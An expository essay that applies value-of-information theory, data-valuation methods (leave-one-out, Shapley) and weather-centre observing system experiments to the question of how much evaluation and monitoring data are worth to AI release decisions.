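# Measuring what evaluation and monitoring data are worth to AI safety decisions by withholding them

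## What makes a data source worth something to a decision?

A withholding test measures what a source of data is worth to a decision. Someone makes the decision with the source, makes it again without it, and compares the results. AI developers, outside evaluators and governments could run such tests on their own evidence about AI models. They pay for many kinds of evidence but rarely know which kinds change their decisions.

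Evaluation data are the results of tests that people run on a model, usually before release. They include results from capability tests, such as a test of whether a model can find security flaws in software, and from alignment audits, in which investigators probe a model for unwanted aims. Monitoring data are records of what a model does in use or in training, and the alerts that people or programs draw from those records. They include usage logs and stored chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts or answers. A data source is one separable stream of either kind, such as a test suite, an outside audit, or a set of logs.

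Developers use these sources to decide whether to release a model, restrict it to certain users or functions, pause it once it is in use, or retrain it. The choice is often narrower than that. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a company it calls RobotCorp, starting with the choice of whether to deploy. It then reframes this as an internal project review's choice of whether to keep paying for the safety controls and evidence that a later deployment decision would need. The paper also specifies who decides, for what purpose, and whether the company could reverse a mistake. A test that has no bearing on the deployment might still settle the budget, so nobody can value a data source before naming the decision.

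Decision-makers can have plenty of data and still lack data that bears on the choice. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that current evaluations mostly measure what models can do, and that people deciding whether to deploy a model lack evidence about what happens once it is in use.

A withholding test compares a control run, which has every source, with a denial run, which lacks one. Weather centres compare forecasts in this way, and medical researchers run randomised trials in which only some of the doctors see a test result. In each case the aim is to change one thing and keep the rest the same. A withholding test measures the difference in loss between the two runs, a quantity statisticians defined long before language models existed.

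### Expected loss with and without the data

Suppose that a decision-maker has to choose among a few actions while some fact about the world remains uncertain. Each combination of action and fact carries a loss, which can be in money, in injuries or in any other unit that adds up sensibly. The expected loss of an action is the average of its possible losses, with each one weighted by its probability. Without data, the best that the decision-maker can do is to pick the single action with the lowest expected loss. With data, the decision-maker can wait for the result and pick a different action for each result. The value of information is the expected loss without the data less the expected loss with it:

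$$v(S) = \min_{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,d)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\min_{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,d)\mid S\big]\Big]$$

$Y$ is the uncertain fact, $d$ the action, $L$ the loss and $S$ the data. In the second term, the minimum is inside the average over results because the decision-maker chooses after seeing the data. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use this definition to model how people work with advice from AI systems. They point out that $v(S)$ is never negative, since a decision-maker can always ignore the data. It is also an upper bound, so someone who uses the data less than perfectly gains less than $v(S)$, and may gain nothing.

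The idea comes from mid-century statistics. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one experiment is better than another whatever losses the statistician faces, a problem he took over from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a book on business decisions that credits Blackwell, put the value of information into the form that people still use. They value a single result by the gain from switching away from the action that looked best beforehand, so a result that doesn't change the action is worth zero. They call the average over all possible results the expected value of sample information. They also define the value of perfect information as the gain from learning the uncertain fact outright, and no real test can be worth more than that.

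A positive value of information does not by itself make a test worth running, because that value is calculated before subtracting the cost of the data. Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the cost in a separate step and call the remainder the expected net gain. For evaluations of machine-learning systems, *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) would also subtract the harm that an evaluation does to people while it is under way. Its example is Tesla's testing of self-driving systems on public roads in California, which drew wide criticism after crashes.

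### A release decision, worked through

This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. A developer has a new model with a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing the model causes a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, in whatever unit the developer uses, and no loss if it is safe. Holding it back causes a loss of 5 either way, because the developer can't use it.

Without a test, releasing the model has an expected loss of 10 (a 10% chance of losing 100) and holding it back has a loss of 5, so the developer holds it back. By the same comparison, release is the better choice only when the probability of danger is below 5%.

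Now the developer runs a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. Among 100 such models, 10 would be dangerous and 90 safe.

- The test flags 17 of them: 8 dangerous models and 9 safe ones. The probability of danger given a flag is 8 in 17, or 47%, so the developer holds these models back, at a cost of 17 × 5 = 85.
- It clears the other 83, of which 2 are dangerous and 81 are safe. The probability of danger given a clear result is 2 in 83, or 2.4%. That is under the cut-off, so the developer releases them, and the 2 dangerous ones cost 200.

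The total loss is 285 for 100 models, so the test lowers the expected loss per model from 5 to 2.85 and is worth 2.15 per model. With perfect information, the developer would hold only the 10 dangerous models, and the expected loss would be 0.5. Perfect information would therefore be worth 4.5 per model, and the test is worth a little under half of that.

All of the 2.15 comes from the test's clear results. The flags contribute nothing, because the developer would have held those 17 models anyway. The clear results lead the developer to release 81 safe models, which avoids a loss of 5 on each, or 405 in total. They also lead it to release 2 dangerous models that it would otherwise have held, and each of those adds 95 to the developer's losses compared with holding it. Subtracting that 190 leaves 215, or 2.15 per model across all 100 models. So a test can be worth having, on the developer's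 own figures, and still lead to dangerous releases that would not have happened without it.

How much this result matters depends on whether 100 is the right figure for the loss from a dangerous release. If the true loss were above 207.5, a 2.4% chance of danger would be too high for the developer to release even the cleared models, so the test would be worth nothing. When a developer holds models by default, the worse the possible accident, the more accurate a test must be to have any value.

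Now suppose that the developer starts out believing that a model of this type is dangerous with probability 0.5%, and everything else stays the same. With no test, the expected loss from release is 0.5, which is less than the loss of 5 from holding back, so the developer releases the model. If the same test is run, 0.4% of all models are dangerous and flagged, and 9.95% are safe and flagged. The probability of danger given a flag is therefore 0.4 in 10.35, or about 3.9%, which is nearly eight times the starting figure but still below the 5% cut-off. The test is worth nothing here because the developer releases the model whether the test flags it, clears it or is never run.

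The same test at four starting beliefs:

| Probability of danger before the test | After a flag | After a clear result | Best choice with no test | Value of the test | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 0.1% | release | 0 | 0.475 |
| 5% | 29.6% | 1.2% | either | 3.325 | 4.75 |
| 10% | 47.1% | 2.4% | hold | 2.15 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 66.7% | 5.3% | hold | 0 | 4.0 |

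The test's accuracy is the same in every row, but it has a positive value only for starting beliefs between about 0.65% and 19.1%. It is worth most at 5%, where the developer has no reason to prefer either choice. At 20% it is useless because even a clear result leaves too much doubt to release, which is the opposite of the reason at 0.5%.

### Belief, decision and outcome

A data source can have three separate effects, which people who praise a test often conflate. It can change what the decision-maker believes, what the decision-maker does, and the outcome, which the formula measures as loss.

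In the 0.5% case, the flag changes the developer's belief, but the model is still released on the same day as it would have been without the test. The rule, from a Stanford lecture slide, is "There is no value-of-information if you will not change your decision." This holds only for the decision in question. The flag might still matter to a later decision, such as how closely to monitor the model after release. That decision has its own losses, so the developer would have to value the flag separately for it.

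A change of decision is easier to observe than a change of belief, because decisions leave records. A discordant case is one in which the decision with the source differs from the decision without it. At a starting belief of 10%, the test produces 83 discordant cases in every 100, and in all of them a model is released that would otherwise have been held. The outcome improves by 5 in 81 of those cases and worsens by 95 in the other 2, which is a net gain. But the number of discordant cases isn't enough to show whether the test helped, because with somewhat different numbers the same 83 could have added up to a loss. Measuring the effect on outcomes requires finding out which models were dangerous, including the ones that nobody released.

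The formula also assumes that the decision-maker reads the data correctly, which real ones don't always do. Amin and colleagues express the effect of an AI system's advice as the most an ideal reasoner could gain from it, minus a penalty for how the actual person uses it. They prove that this split is exact for a family of loss functions that includes squared error. When the penalty is larger than the gain, the person decides worse with the advice than without it. The error they study most closely is correlation neglect, which means treating two sources that share evidence as independent.

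The release example shows how this can do harm. Suppose the developer with a starting belief of 0.5% sees the flag in two reports, one of which repeats the other. If the developer mistakes the repeat for independent confirmation, they will calculate a 24% chance of danger, when the correct figure is still 3.9%. They will then hold every flagged model. About 10 in 100 models are flagged, and almost all of those are safe, so the expected loss rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. Although the second report contains no false statement, the developer would have been better off with neither report.

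*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) reaches a similar result in a different way. The decision-maker in its model reasons correctly but has to pay for further checks. Advice can change her beliefs so that a valuable check no longer seems worth its cost. She then saves that cost, but her final decision can be worse than it would have been without the advice. The paper recommends that audits of AI advice record follow-up testing, verification and search as well as the final choice.

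Both effects matter when interpreting a withholding test. The denial run shows what people do without the source, including what they look up instead. The difference between the two runs is therefore the value of the data as these people use them. It can be well below the value in the formula, or even negative.

### Whose losses, and which options

A test's value, unlike its accuracy, depends on who is using it to make a decision. Two organisations that agree on every fact about a model can therefore rightly put different values on the same result.

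Safety data is worth most to people who are close to undecided, and they are not necessarily the people who care most about safety. In the example with a 10% belief, the test is worth 2.15 when holding the model back means a loss of 5. For a government agency that loses very little from delay, the loss might be 1, with everything else unchanged. The agency holds the model by default and would still hold it after a clear result, since a 2.4% chance of losing 100 is worse than a certain loss of 1, so the test is worth nothing to the agency. The test is also worth nothing to a company for which a delay would be ruinous, at a loss of 50. The company releases by default and would release even after a flag, because a 47% chance of losing 100 is slightly better than a certain loss of 50. When the loss from holding is 10, the test is worth 6.3, almost three times the original figure.

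A data source's value also depends on which actions are available. Suppose the developer can also restrict the model, which causes a loss of 2 for any model but reduces the damage from a dangerous one from 100 to 25. At the 0.5% belief, where the test was worthless, a flag now makes restriction the best choice, and the test is worth about 0.09. At 10%, the test's value drops from 2.15 to 1.65 because, with no test, restricting is already better than holding. A developer with graded responses can use weaker evidence than one who can only say yes or no, but having more options doesn't make every source more valuable.

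Blackwell showed that one test can sometimes be better than another whatever the decision. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* calls one signal at least as informative as another if every decision-maker who reasons correctly can do at least as well with it. This holds exactly when someone could produce the lesser signal, called a garbling, by adding randomness to the better one. Suppose a colleague relays the result of the release test but gets it backwards one time in ten, at random. At the 10% belief, the relayed result is worth 1.22, while the original was worth 2.15. No choice of losses or starting belief can make the relayed result worth more than the original. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this to a model's picture of the world, concluding that if the picture is a garbling of reality, decisions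 suffer whatever the objective.

Most pairs of tests can't be ranked so neatly. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when a question has two possible answers, such as dangerous or safe, comparing tests means comparing their false alarms and misses. A test can easily be better on one and worse on the other. A stricter test, for example, might catch only 50% of dangerous models but clear 99% of safe ones. If the developer starts with a 10% belief that the model is dangerous, this test is worth nothing, because a clear result still leaves a 5.3% chance of danger and the developer still holds the model. The original test is worth 2.15 at that starting belief. At a starting belief of 0.5%, the stricter test is worth about 0.19, because a flag raises the probability of danger to 20% and the developer holds the model, while the original test is worth nothing.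 A single ranking of safety tests that ignores who will use them and for what would therefore be wrong for some users.

Comparing the value of information across decisions takes care, even within one organisation. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* considers departments that face different choices and report the value of their information to headquarters. Two common measures are the rise in expected utility and the highest price the department would pay. The paper proves that these measures rank sources alike across departments only if utility is linear. In the release example, that means a loss of 100 counts exactly twenty times as much as a loss of 5. An organisation that gives large losses more than proportional weight would have to choose one measure first, and the paper advises against expected utility in that case.

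### Sources that repeat or complete each other

So far the developer has had one test, but real decisions use many sources, and the worth of each depends on the others. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) defines the marginal value of a signal as the value of having it with the others minus the value of the others alone. In the notation above, the marginal value of source $A$ to someone who already has $B$ is $v(A,B) - v(B)$. Withholding one source measures this quantity, as long as people use the data well.

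The developer with the 10% belief might also have an exact duplicate of the test, which flags whatever the original flags. Either copy alone is worth 2.15, and so is the pair, because the second result adds nothing to the first. The leave-one-out value of a source is the increase in expected loss when that source is removed and all the others stay. It is 0 for each copy, because removing one leaves the expected loss at 2.85. A developer who cancelled both tests because each had a leave-one-out value of 0 would raise the expected loss back to 5.

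*Data Shapley* (2019), by Ghorbani and Zou, raises an objection to leave-one-out from another direction. The paper deals with the value of training data, and it argues that a fair valuation should meet certain conditions, such as giving zero to a data point that never helps in any combination, which leave-one-out fails to satisfy. The only measure that does satisfy them, up to a constant, is the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley (one of the three researchers from whom Blackwell took his question) proposed it for sharing out the winnings of a group of players. Let the sources arrive one at a time, credit each with the improvement it brings on arrival, and average the credit over every possible order of arrival. With $n$ sources there are $n!$ possible orders. If $P_\pi$ stands for the sources that arrive before source $i$ in the order $\pi$, the Shapley value of $i$ is

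$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(P_\pi, i) - v(P_\pi)\Big]$$

Two copies of the test can be added in two orders. The copy added first contributes 2.15 and the second contributes 0, so each copy's Shapley value is the average, 1.075. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) notes that Shapley values always sum to the value of the whole set, which here is 2.15. Leave-one-out values don't necessarily sum to that total.

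The values 0, 2.15 and 1.075 are consistent because they apply to different questions. A developer deciding whether to stop paying for one test, with everything else in place, should use the leave-one-out value, which is 0, so one copy can be dropped with no loss. A developer considering giving up this type of testing altogether needs the value of the pair, which is 2.15. The Shapley value, 1.075, is for dividing credit or money among suppliers who jointly produced a result. It is a poor guide to what to cut, because the developer loses nothing by cancelling one copy and 2.15 by cancelling both, and has no option that loses 1.075.

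This pattern is well known from work on data for machine learning. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves a general form of it. When several data points cover the same need, each has a leave-one-out value of zero, and the Shapley value splits the worth of the need equally among them. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) shows that Shapley values do not reveal redundancy, since two AI models with identical responses each get a credit of one half even though either could be removed without any effect. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) describes the Shapley value as the unique measure that meets four axioms, and one of the standard axioms is that identical contributors get identical shares. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) criticizes that axiom with an example in which a data packager copies a whole dataset, adds nothing,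 and collects half of the value that the original creators had earned. Similarly, if a government paid auditors for safety evaluations by Shapley value, a firm that re-ran a competitor's test suite would take half of the competitor's fee.

Exact copies are the extreme case. Suppose instead that the second test is as accurate as the first but makes its mistakes independently, so each test has an 80% chance of flagging a dangerous model that the other misses. At the 10% belief, the developer releases only models that both tests clear, and the pair is worth 3.265. Each test has a leave-one-out value of 1.115, which is less than the 2.15 it would be worth alone.

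At the 0.5% belief, one flag raises the probability of danger to only 3.9%, which is below the cut-off, so neither test is worth anything alone. Two flags raise it to 24%, well over the cut-off, so the pair is worth about 0.25. Amin and colleagues give a medical case with the same structure. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm on 1% of healthy people. A positive from one of them means only a 6.5% chance of disease, but a positive from both means an 83.1% chance.

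| Two sources held together | Each one alone | The pair | Leave-one-out value of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies, 10% belief | 2.15 | 2.15 | 0 | 1.075 |
| Independent tests, 10% belief | 2.15 | 3.265 | 1.115 | 1.63 |
| Independent tests, 0.5% belief | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

In the bottom row, the leave-one-out values add up to twice what the pair is worth, because removing either test destroys the whole benefit. Economists call sources complements when each makes the other more valuable and substitutes when each makes the other less valuable. *When are Signals Complements or Substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2010) reserves these terms for pairs that behave the same way in all decision problems. The two independent tests are neither by that standard, because they act as substitutes for a developer who starts at 10% and as complements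 for one who starts at 0.5%. A source that is redundant for one safety decision may therefore not be redundant for another decision that uses the same sources.

Exact copies are probably rare among real safety data, but partial copies should be common, for instance when an outside auditor starts from the developer's test results. Amin and colleagues model this with a pool of separate clues, of which the adviser and the decision-maker each see some. They measure overlap as the share of the adviser's clues that the decision-maker already has. For a decision-maker who reasons correctly, the marginal value of the advice falls as the overlap grows and as the decision-maker's own information improves. An adviser can therefore improve on every standard benchmark and still add little, if the improvement lies in things the decision-maker already knew.

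The number of runs a withholding test needs depends on how it measures a source's value. To get the leave-one-out value of each of ten sources, an organisation needs one control run and ten denial runs. An exact Shapley value needs a result for every subset of the sources, which is 1,024 results for ten sources. If each run requires reviewers to decide again from a reduced file, a few dozen runs may be feasible. If the model was also trained on the data, each run may require retraining it.

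## How do weather centres measure what an observation is worth?

Weather centres have run withholding tests, which they call observing system experiments, for decades. One reason is the cost of satellites. Dance, of the University of Reading, notes that new ones cost billions of pounds, so decisions to build them depend on evidence of how much their data would improve forecasts.

A global forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called the analysis. Instruments leave large gaps, so forecasters take a short forecast from a few hours earlier, called the background, and correct it with the latest observations, giving more weight to whichever is likely to have the smaller error. This process is called data assimilation. *GraphDOP* (Alexe, Boucher and colleagues, 2024) reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental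 organisation that produces global forecasts, assimilates over 20 million observations every 12 hours.

### An observing system experiment, step by step

Researchers choose a past period for which they have all the observations. In the control run, they assimilate every observation, cycle by cycle, as in daily forecasting. In the denial run, they repeat this without one type of observation. They start forecasts from both sets of analyses, score them against the same reference, and test whether the difference in scores is larger than chance would produce. That difference is the leave-one-out value of the observation type, in units of forecast error.

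The two runs diverge gradually because each analysis supplies the background for the next. A denial run therefore begins with traces of the withheld data, so researchers leave its first few days out of the statistics. After that, the other observations make up for part of the loss, because the assimilation gives them more weight when the background gets worse.

The more observations remain, the better they make up for a withheld one. ECMWF (2024) illustrates this in its training slides with a single quantity, such as the temperature at one place, for which the background and every observation are equally accurate. After $n$ observations, the average squared error is $1/(1+n)$ of the background's. The first observation therefore lowers the squared error from 1 to 0.5, while the tenth lowers it only from 0.100 to 0.091.

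Healy, Bormann and colleagues (2024), in *Methods for assessing the impact of current and future components*, advise against removing most of the other observations before a test, which some researchers do to make the effect of the remaining ones easier to see. An observation type with an uncorrected bias can appear to help when few others are used, but do harm in the complete system. They also warn against adding types one after another, because the benefit credited to each type then depends on the order. Weather centres mostly avoid that problem by starting from the full set and removing one type, which is also closer to the choice they face when an instrument fails or a budget shrinks.

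Scoring the forecasts is difficult because nobody has a record of the true state of the atmosphere. Researchers instead compare them with the run's own later analyses, the centre's operational analyses, or observations. Healy and colleagues describe an experiment that withheld all conventional observations, meaning those from weather stations, balloons, aircraft and other sources that aren't satellites. At 12 hours ahead, wind forecasts high over the northern hemisphere looked 40% worse when scored against operational analyses, but only 10% worse against observations. At two days ahead, the figures were 10% and 5%.

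Scoring forecasts against the operational analyses favours the control run, because both use the withheld data and so share some of its errors. A run's own analyses stay close to the short forecasts that went into them, so a forecast can score well against them without being accurate. Adding good observations can even worsen the scores, because it moves the analysis further from the forecast. The choice of reference matters less at longer ranges, where the forecast's errors are much larger than the reference's. A withholding test on a safety review would be biased towards the full review in the same way as the operational analyses are towards the control run if researchers treated the full review's verdict as the truth and marked the reduced review against it.

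Researchers must also choose what to score. For forecasts several days ahead, ECMWF often uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), about 5.5 km up, because a map of that height shows the large weather systems. Healy and colleagues regard a statistically significant improvement in this measure in five-day forecasts outside the tropics as an unambiguous sign that an observation type helps. The measure is less suitable for local forecasts. Hu, Dance and colleagues (2025), in *On methods for assessment of the value of observations*, explain that if a forecast puts a storm slightly in the wrong place, a point-by-point score counts the error twice, once where the storm occurred and once where it was forecast. They add that rankings of observation types depend strongly on the score and on how far ahead the forecast is. Satellite sounders and balloons usually matter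 most for global forecasts, while radar and aircraft can matter more for regional ones.

The last step, the significance test, makes these experiments long. The atmosphere is chaotic, so even a purely technical change to the software leads to different forecasts a few days later, some better and some worse. Researchers compare the two runs forecast by forecast, which removes the variation that both share, such as the larger errors of winter, but a lot of noise remains. Healy and colleagues give the example of adding one microwave sounder, a satellite instrument that measures temperature at different heights, to the full system. This lowers the day-5 error by about 0.5%, which takes at least 500 forecasts to detect. At two forecasts a day, that means more than eight months of weather. An effect half as large would need about four times as many forecasts.

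### Four denials in two forecasting systems

*A comparison of observing system experiments* (Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues at ECMWF, August 2026) reports the same denials in two very different systems. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) calculates the weather from physical equations. The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which ECMWF has run operationally since February 2025, is a neural network trained on past analyses. AIFS can't yet produce its own starting point, so it starts from IFS analyses.

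The researchers made five sets of analyses with IFS. One was the control, with all observations, and each of the others lacked one type:

- conventional observations, including weather stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft
- satellite measurements of microwave radiation
- satellite measurements of infrared radiation
- radio occultation, in which satellites measure how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites

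They then used both systems to start ten-day forecasts from the same analyses every 12 hours. The experiment covered June to August 2022 and December 2022 to February 2023. Leaving out the first four days of each period gives about 350 forecasts for each run. By Healy and colleagues' figures, that is too few to detect the effect of a single satellite sounder, but Bormann and colleagues removed whole classes of instrument.

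To save computation, they ran the assimilation on a grid with a spacing of about 27 km, instead of the 9 km used in the operational system. Most of the computation in such an experiment goes into repeating the assimilation. Including AIFS added little, because a data-driven model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. The coarser grid leaves some doubt about the exact percentages. For a related kind of experiment, Healy and colleagues expect a lower resolution to give similar results for most types of observation, but not all.

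With all observations included, AIFS was clearly more accurate than IFS in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where most weather happens. Its errors in the middle and upper troposphere were mostly 10% to 25% smaller. Both systems lost roughly similar amounts of skill when observations were missing, but AIFS tended to lose more.

| Region | Most damaging loss for AIFS | AIFS's losses compared with IFS's | AIFS's lead at day 5 with all data |
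|---|---|---|---|
| Northern hemisphere outside the tropics | conventional | somewhat larger | about half a day |
| Southern hemisphere outside the tropics | microwave | larger and longer-lasting | about one day |
| Tropics | conventional | at least double for high-level wind at day 5 | about one and a half days |

The third column leaves out radio occultation, for which the two systems' losses in the troposphere were similar. IFS, too, was damaged most by removing conventional data in the north and microwave data in the south. Stations, balloons and aircraft are densest in the northern hemisphere, so removing them does the most damage there.

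The largest losses came from removing microwave data in the south or conventional data in the north. With either missing, a five-day AIFS forecast was about as good as a forecast for six hours further ahead would have been with all the data. AIFS leads IFS by much more than that, between half a day and a day and a half. So although AIFS is more vulnerable to missing data, on these measures it would still forecast better with one type of observation missing than IFS would with all of them.

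The value of a data source depends on the system that uses it. In IFS, radio occultation had a very strong effect on winds in the lower stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere, especially over the tropics. In AIFS, that effect was much weaker and had mostly disappeared after day 4. AIFS represents the atmosphere at 13 levels, only one of them above the 100 hPa level, and its training gave higher levels less weight. Bormann and colleagues think this focus on the troposphere probably explains the difference, and they want to repeat the test when AIFS has more levels in the stratosphere. An agency that used only the AIFS results to decide which satellites to fund would underrate the value of radio occultation to forecasters who use IFS for the stratosphere.

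The results for IFS closely resemble those of a similar set of denials seven years earlier. The main change is that radio occultation now has a larger effect, as expected, because the system takes in many more of these measurements. Over the northern hemisphere, conventional data had the largest effect on IFS in winter, but microwave data had a comparable effect in summer, so a test on one season alone would have given a different ranking. In AIFS, every type of data had a larger effect from June to August, in both hemispheres, and Bormann and colleagues don't fully understand why.

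### Missing information or unfamiliar inputs

There are two possible reasons why AIFS loses more than IFS, and they lead to different conclusions about the value of the data.

One reason is that AIFS is the more accurate model. Forecast error comes partly from errors in the starting point and partly from the model, so the starting point accounts for a larger share of the error when the model is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting point contributes 4 to the squared error of both systems, and that the model contributes 12 in one and 5 in the other. The typical errors are the square roots of 16 and 9, or 4 and 3. If a denial raises the starting point's contribution to 5, the typical error grows by 3.1% in the first system and 5.4% in the second, even though both lost the same information. This would fit the results for the tropics, where AIFS has both its largest lead and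 its largest losses.

The other reason is that AIFS may do badly on analyses that differ from those it learned from, whether or not they are less accurate. ECMWF saw this when it tested cycle 50r1, a new version of IFS. The new analyses were more accurate than the old ones, but AIFS forecasts from them were at first significantly worse. ECMWF had to fine-tune AIFS, or train it further, on a sample of the new analyses before AIFS could use them properly. According to its implementation page, ECMWF put a new version of the AIFS ensemble, a set of parallel forecasts, into service on 12 May 2026, the same day as cycle 50r1.

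A denial also changes the analyses themselves. Without conventional observations, average sea-level pressure in the analyses fell by up to 2 hPa at high latitudes, and the lower tropical atmosphere cooled by more than 0.4 °C in places. Temperature and wind also varied less than usual. Removing any other type of observation generally shifted average temperatures in the troposphere by less than 0.2 °C. AIFS's losses also exceed those of IFS most consistently when conventional data are withheld, as one would expect if unfamiliar inputs were part of the cause.

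Unfamiliar inputs can't be the whole cause, because the analyses shifted in both seasons but AIFS lost more skill from June to August. Bormann and colleagues conclude that both reasons probably contribute and that unfamiliar inputs may well matter more, particularly where the analyses changed most. They did not fine-tune AIFS for any of the denials. Fine-tuning it on analyses made without conventional data and repeating the forecasts would show how much of the lost skill comes back. The recovered skill would be the part lost to unfamiliarity, and the remaining loss would be closer to the value of the missing information.

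Until someone does this, the AIFS figures estimate what would happen if the data disappeared tomorrow and nobody adapted the system. They probably overstate the loss that would remain after ECMWF adapted it. The same ambiguity would affect a test in which reviewers who are used to a full safety file suddenly receive a shorter one. They may make worse decisions because they lack the evidence, or because they aren't used to working without it.

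The problem can be much larger than it is for AIFS. ECMWF is also developing a system that learns directly from observations, with no physics-based analysis in between. When researchers withheld observations from a very early version, its forecasts degraded by up to a hundred times as much as those of IFS. Bormann and colleagues report a suggestion that fine-tuning, or training that accounts for missing observations, could reduce this degradation, but nobody has confirmed it yet.

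In all of these denials, the researchers removed observations only from the starting points of new forecasts. AIFS had already learned from past analyses built with all kinds of observations, so the denials didn't measure what the observations had contributed to training. Dance writes that it isn't yet clear how to measure the effect of particular observations on the training of such models. Removing them from the training data would mean retraining the model, which is very expensive for a large language model.

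### Crediting every observation from a single run

A centre with dozens of instruments can't practically do a separate denial run for each one. Forecast sensitivity to observation impact (FSOI) instead uses a single run that includes every observation to estimate how much each one contributes.

The method compares two forecasts for the same moment. One starts from the latest analysis and looks 24 hours ahead. The other starts from the background, which contains only older observations, so it is in effect a 36-hour forecast. If the first is better, the credit goes to the observations that turned the background into the analysis. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, slightly simplified, the change in error is

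$$\delta e = (x_a - x_t)^{\top} C\,(x_a - x_t) \;-\; (x_b - x_t)^{\top} C\,(x_b - x_t)$$

Here $x_a$ is the forecast from the analysis, $x_b$ is the forecast from the background, and $x_t$ is the later analysis used as the truth. The matrix $C$ weights errors in wind, temperature and other variables so that they add up to one number, usually an energy. A negative $\delta e$ means the observations reduced the forecast error.

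Researchers then use a simplified, linear version of the forecast model to trace $\delta e$ back to the starting time. This shows how much a small change in each observation would have changed the error. They multiply that sensitivity by the gap between the observation and the background to get the observation's share of $\delta e$. They can add up the shares for any group of observations, such as those from one instrument, country or weather station.

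This detail is useful where a denial run would show nothing. Healy and colleagues used FSOI to show that a report from a surface weather station in the Pacific Islands has more than four times the impact of one from the United States or Europe. Few stations report from there, so the effect of removing them would be hard to detect in a denial run, but the FSOI figure helped make the case for continued funding. FSOI also shows that only slightly more than half of all observations improve the forecast, and that the benefit comes from a small average gain over millions of them.

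FSOI and denial often disagree. *Observation Impact Metrics in NWP* (Eyre, 2021) notes that the FSOI figure for an observation type is usually the larger of the two. The earlier example with ten equally good observations shows why. Together they reduce the squared error from 1 to 0.091, a benefit of 0.909. FSOI divides that benefit among them, so each gets about 0.091. But removing one observation raises the squared error only from 0.091 to 0.100, because the other nine supply most of the same information. That loss of 0.009 is about a tenth of the benefit FSOI assigns to the observation. Removing a type with 20% of the FSOI total may therefore raise forecast errors by much less than 20%.

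Like Shapley values, then, FSOI shares add up to the total but don't show what happens when a source goes away.

FSOI can also get the sign wrong. If the assimilation gives a type of observation too much weight, that type can make forecasts worse, and a denial run will show that they improve without it. Healy and colleagues warn that FSOI may still give it an especially large positive score. The method also uses a linear approximation that holds for only about two days, so it can't directly measure the effect on a five-day forecast. For these reasons, ECMWF uses FSOI mainly for diagnosis and relies on observing system experiments when deciding whether to bring a new type of observation into service.

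### Instruments that nobody has built yet

Neither method works for a satellite that has only been proposed, so researchers run an observing system simulation experiment, in which they simulate both the atmosphere and the observations.

To estimate the value of a proposed instrument, weather centres first run a detailed weather model for a long period and treat its output, called the nature run, as the truth. They calculate what the proposed instrument and every existing one would have measured in this simulated atmosphere, and add realistic errors. A second forecasting system then assimilates the simulated data, once with the new instrument and once without it. The researchers can easily score both runs because they know the exact state of the simulated atmosphere, unlike that of the real one.

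The results depend on how realistic the simulation is. Hu and colleagues describe two shortcuts that can make a new instrument look better than it is. Some studies use the same model for the nature run and for the forecasts, so the forecasts have none of the model error that real ones have. Others simulate only part of the existing observing system, which leaves more gaps for the new instrument to fill than there would be in reality. One remedy is to run the same data-denial experiment with real and simulated data, and adjust the simulation until the results are comparable. Even then, the experiment shows what the instrument would be worth with today's assimilation software, which may change before the satellite flies, possibly a decade later.

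These experiments are also demanding to run. ECMWF supplies nature runs to others but doesn't carry out the full experiments itself. It uses a less demanding method, running several assimilations in parallel, each with slightly different random errors. The spread between their analyses indicates how uncertain the analysis is, so a new data source that narrows the spread should be worth something. Such estimates informed the international target of 20,000 radio occultation measurements a day.

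Simulated data can make the parallel runs agree more closely without making them more accurate, so a narrower spread doesn't prove that the analyses are closer to the truth. Healy and colleagues are still fairly confident in the method because they checked it on COSMIC-2, a group of radio occultation satellites, and found that the real data narrowed the spread by almost as much as the simulated data. This shows that the simulation was realistic, but measuring how much accuracy improved requires real forecasts.

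### The missing aircraft reports of 2020

Weather centres sometimes lose a data source without planning to. Many airliners automatically report wind and temperature, and when the COVID-19 pandemic grounded them, the number of reports fell by about 75% between mid-March and mid-April 2020. It was back to almost half the normal level by July (Ingleby, 2021, *Aircraft data, Covid-19 and global weather forecasting*).

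Two studies of the effect reached opposite conclusions. *COVID-19 Pandemic Imperils Weather Forecast* (Chen, 2020) compared forecasts from March to May 2020 with those from the same months of 2017 to 2019. It found that forecasts of surface weather had become much worse over remote regions and over regions with heavy air traffic, such as North America and southeast China. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Weather Forecasts* (Ingleby, Candy and colleagues, 2021) found it hard to see any significant loss of skill in global forecasting systems.

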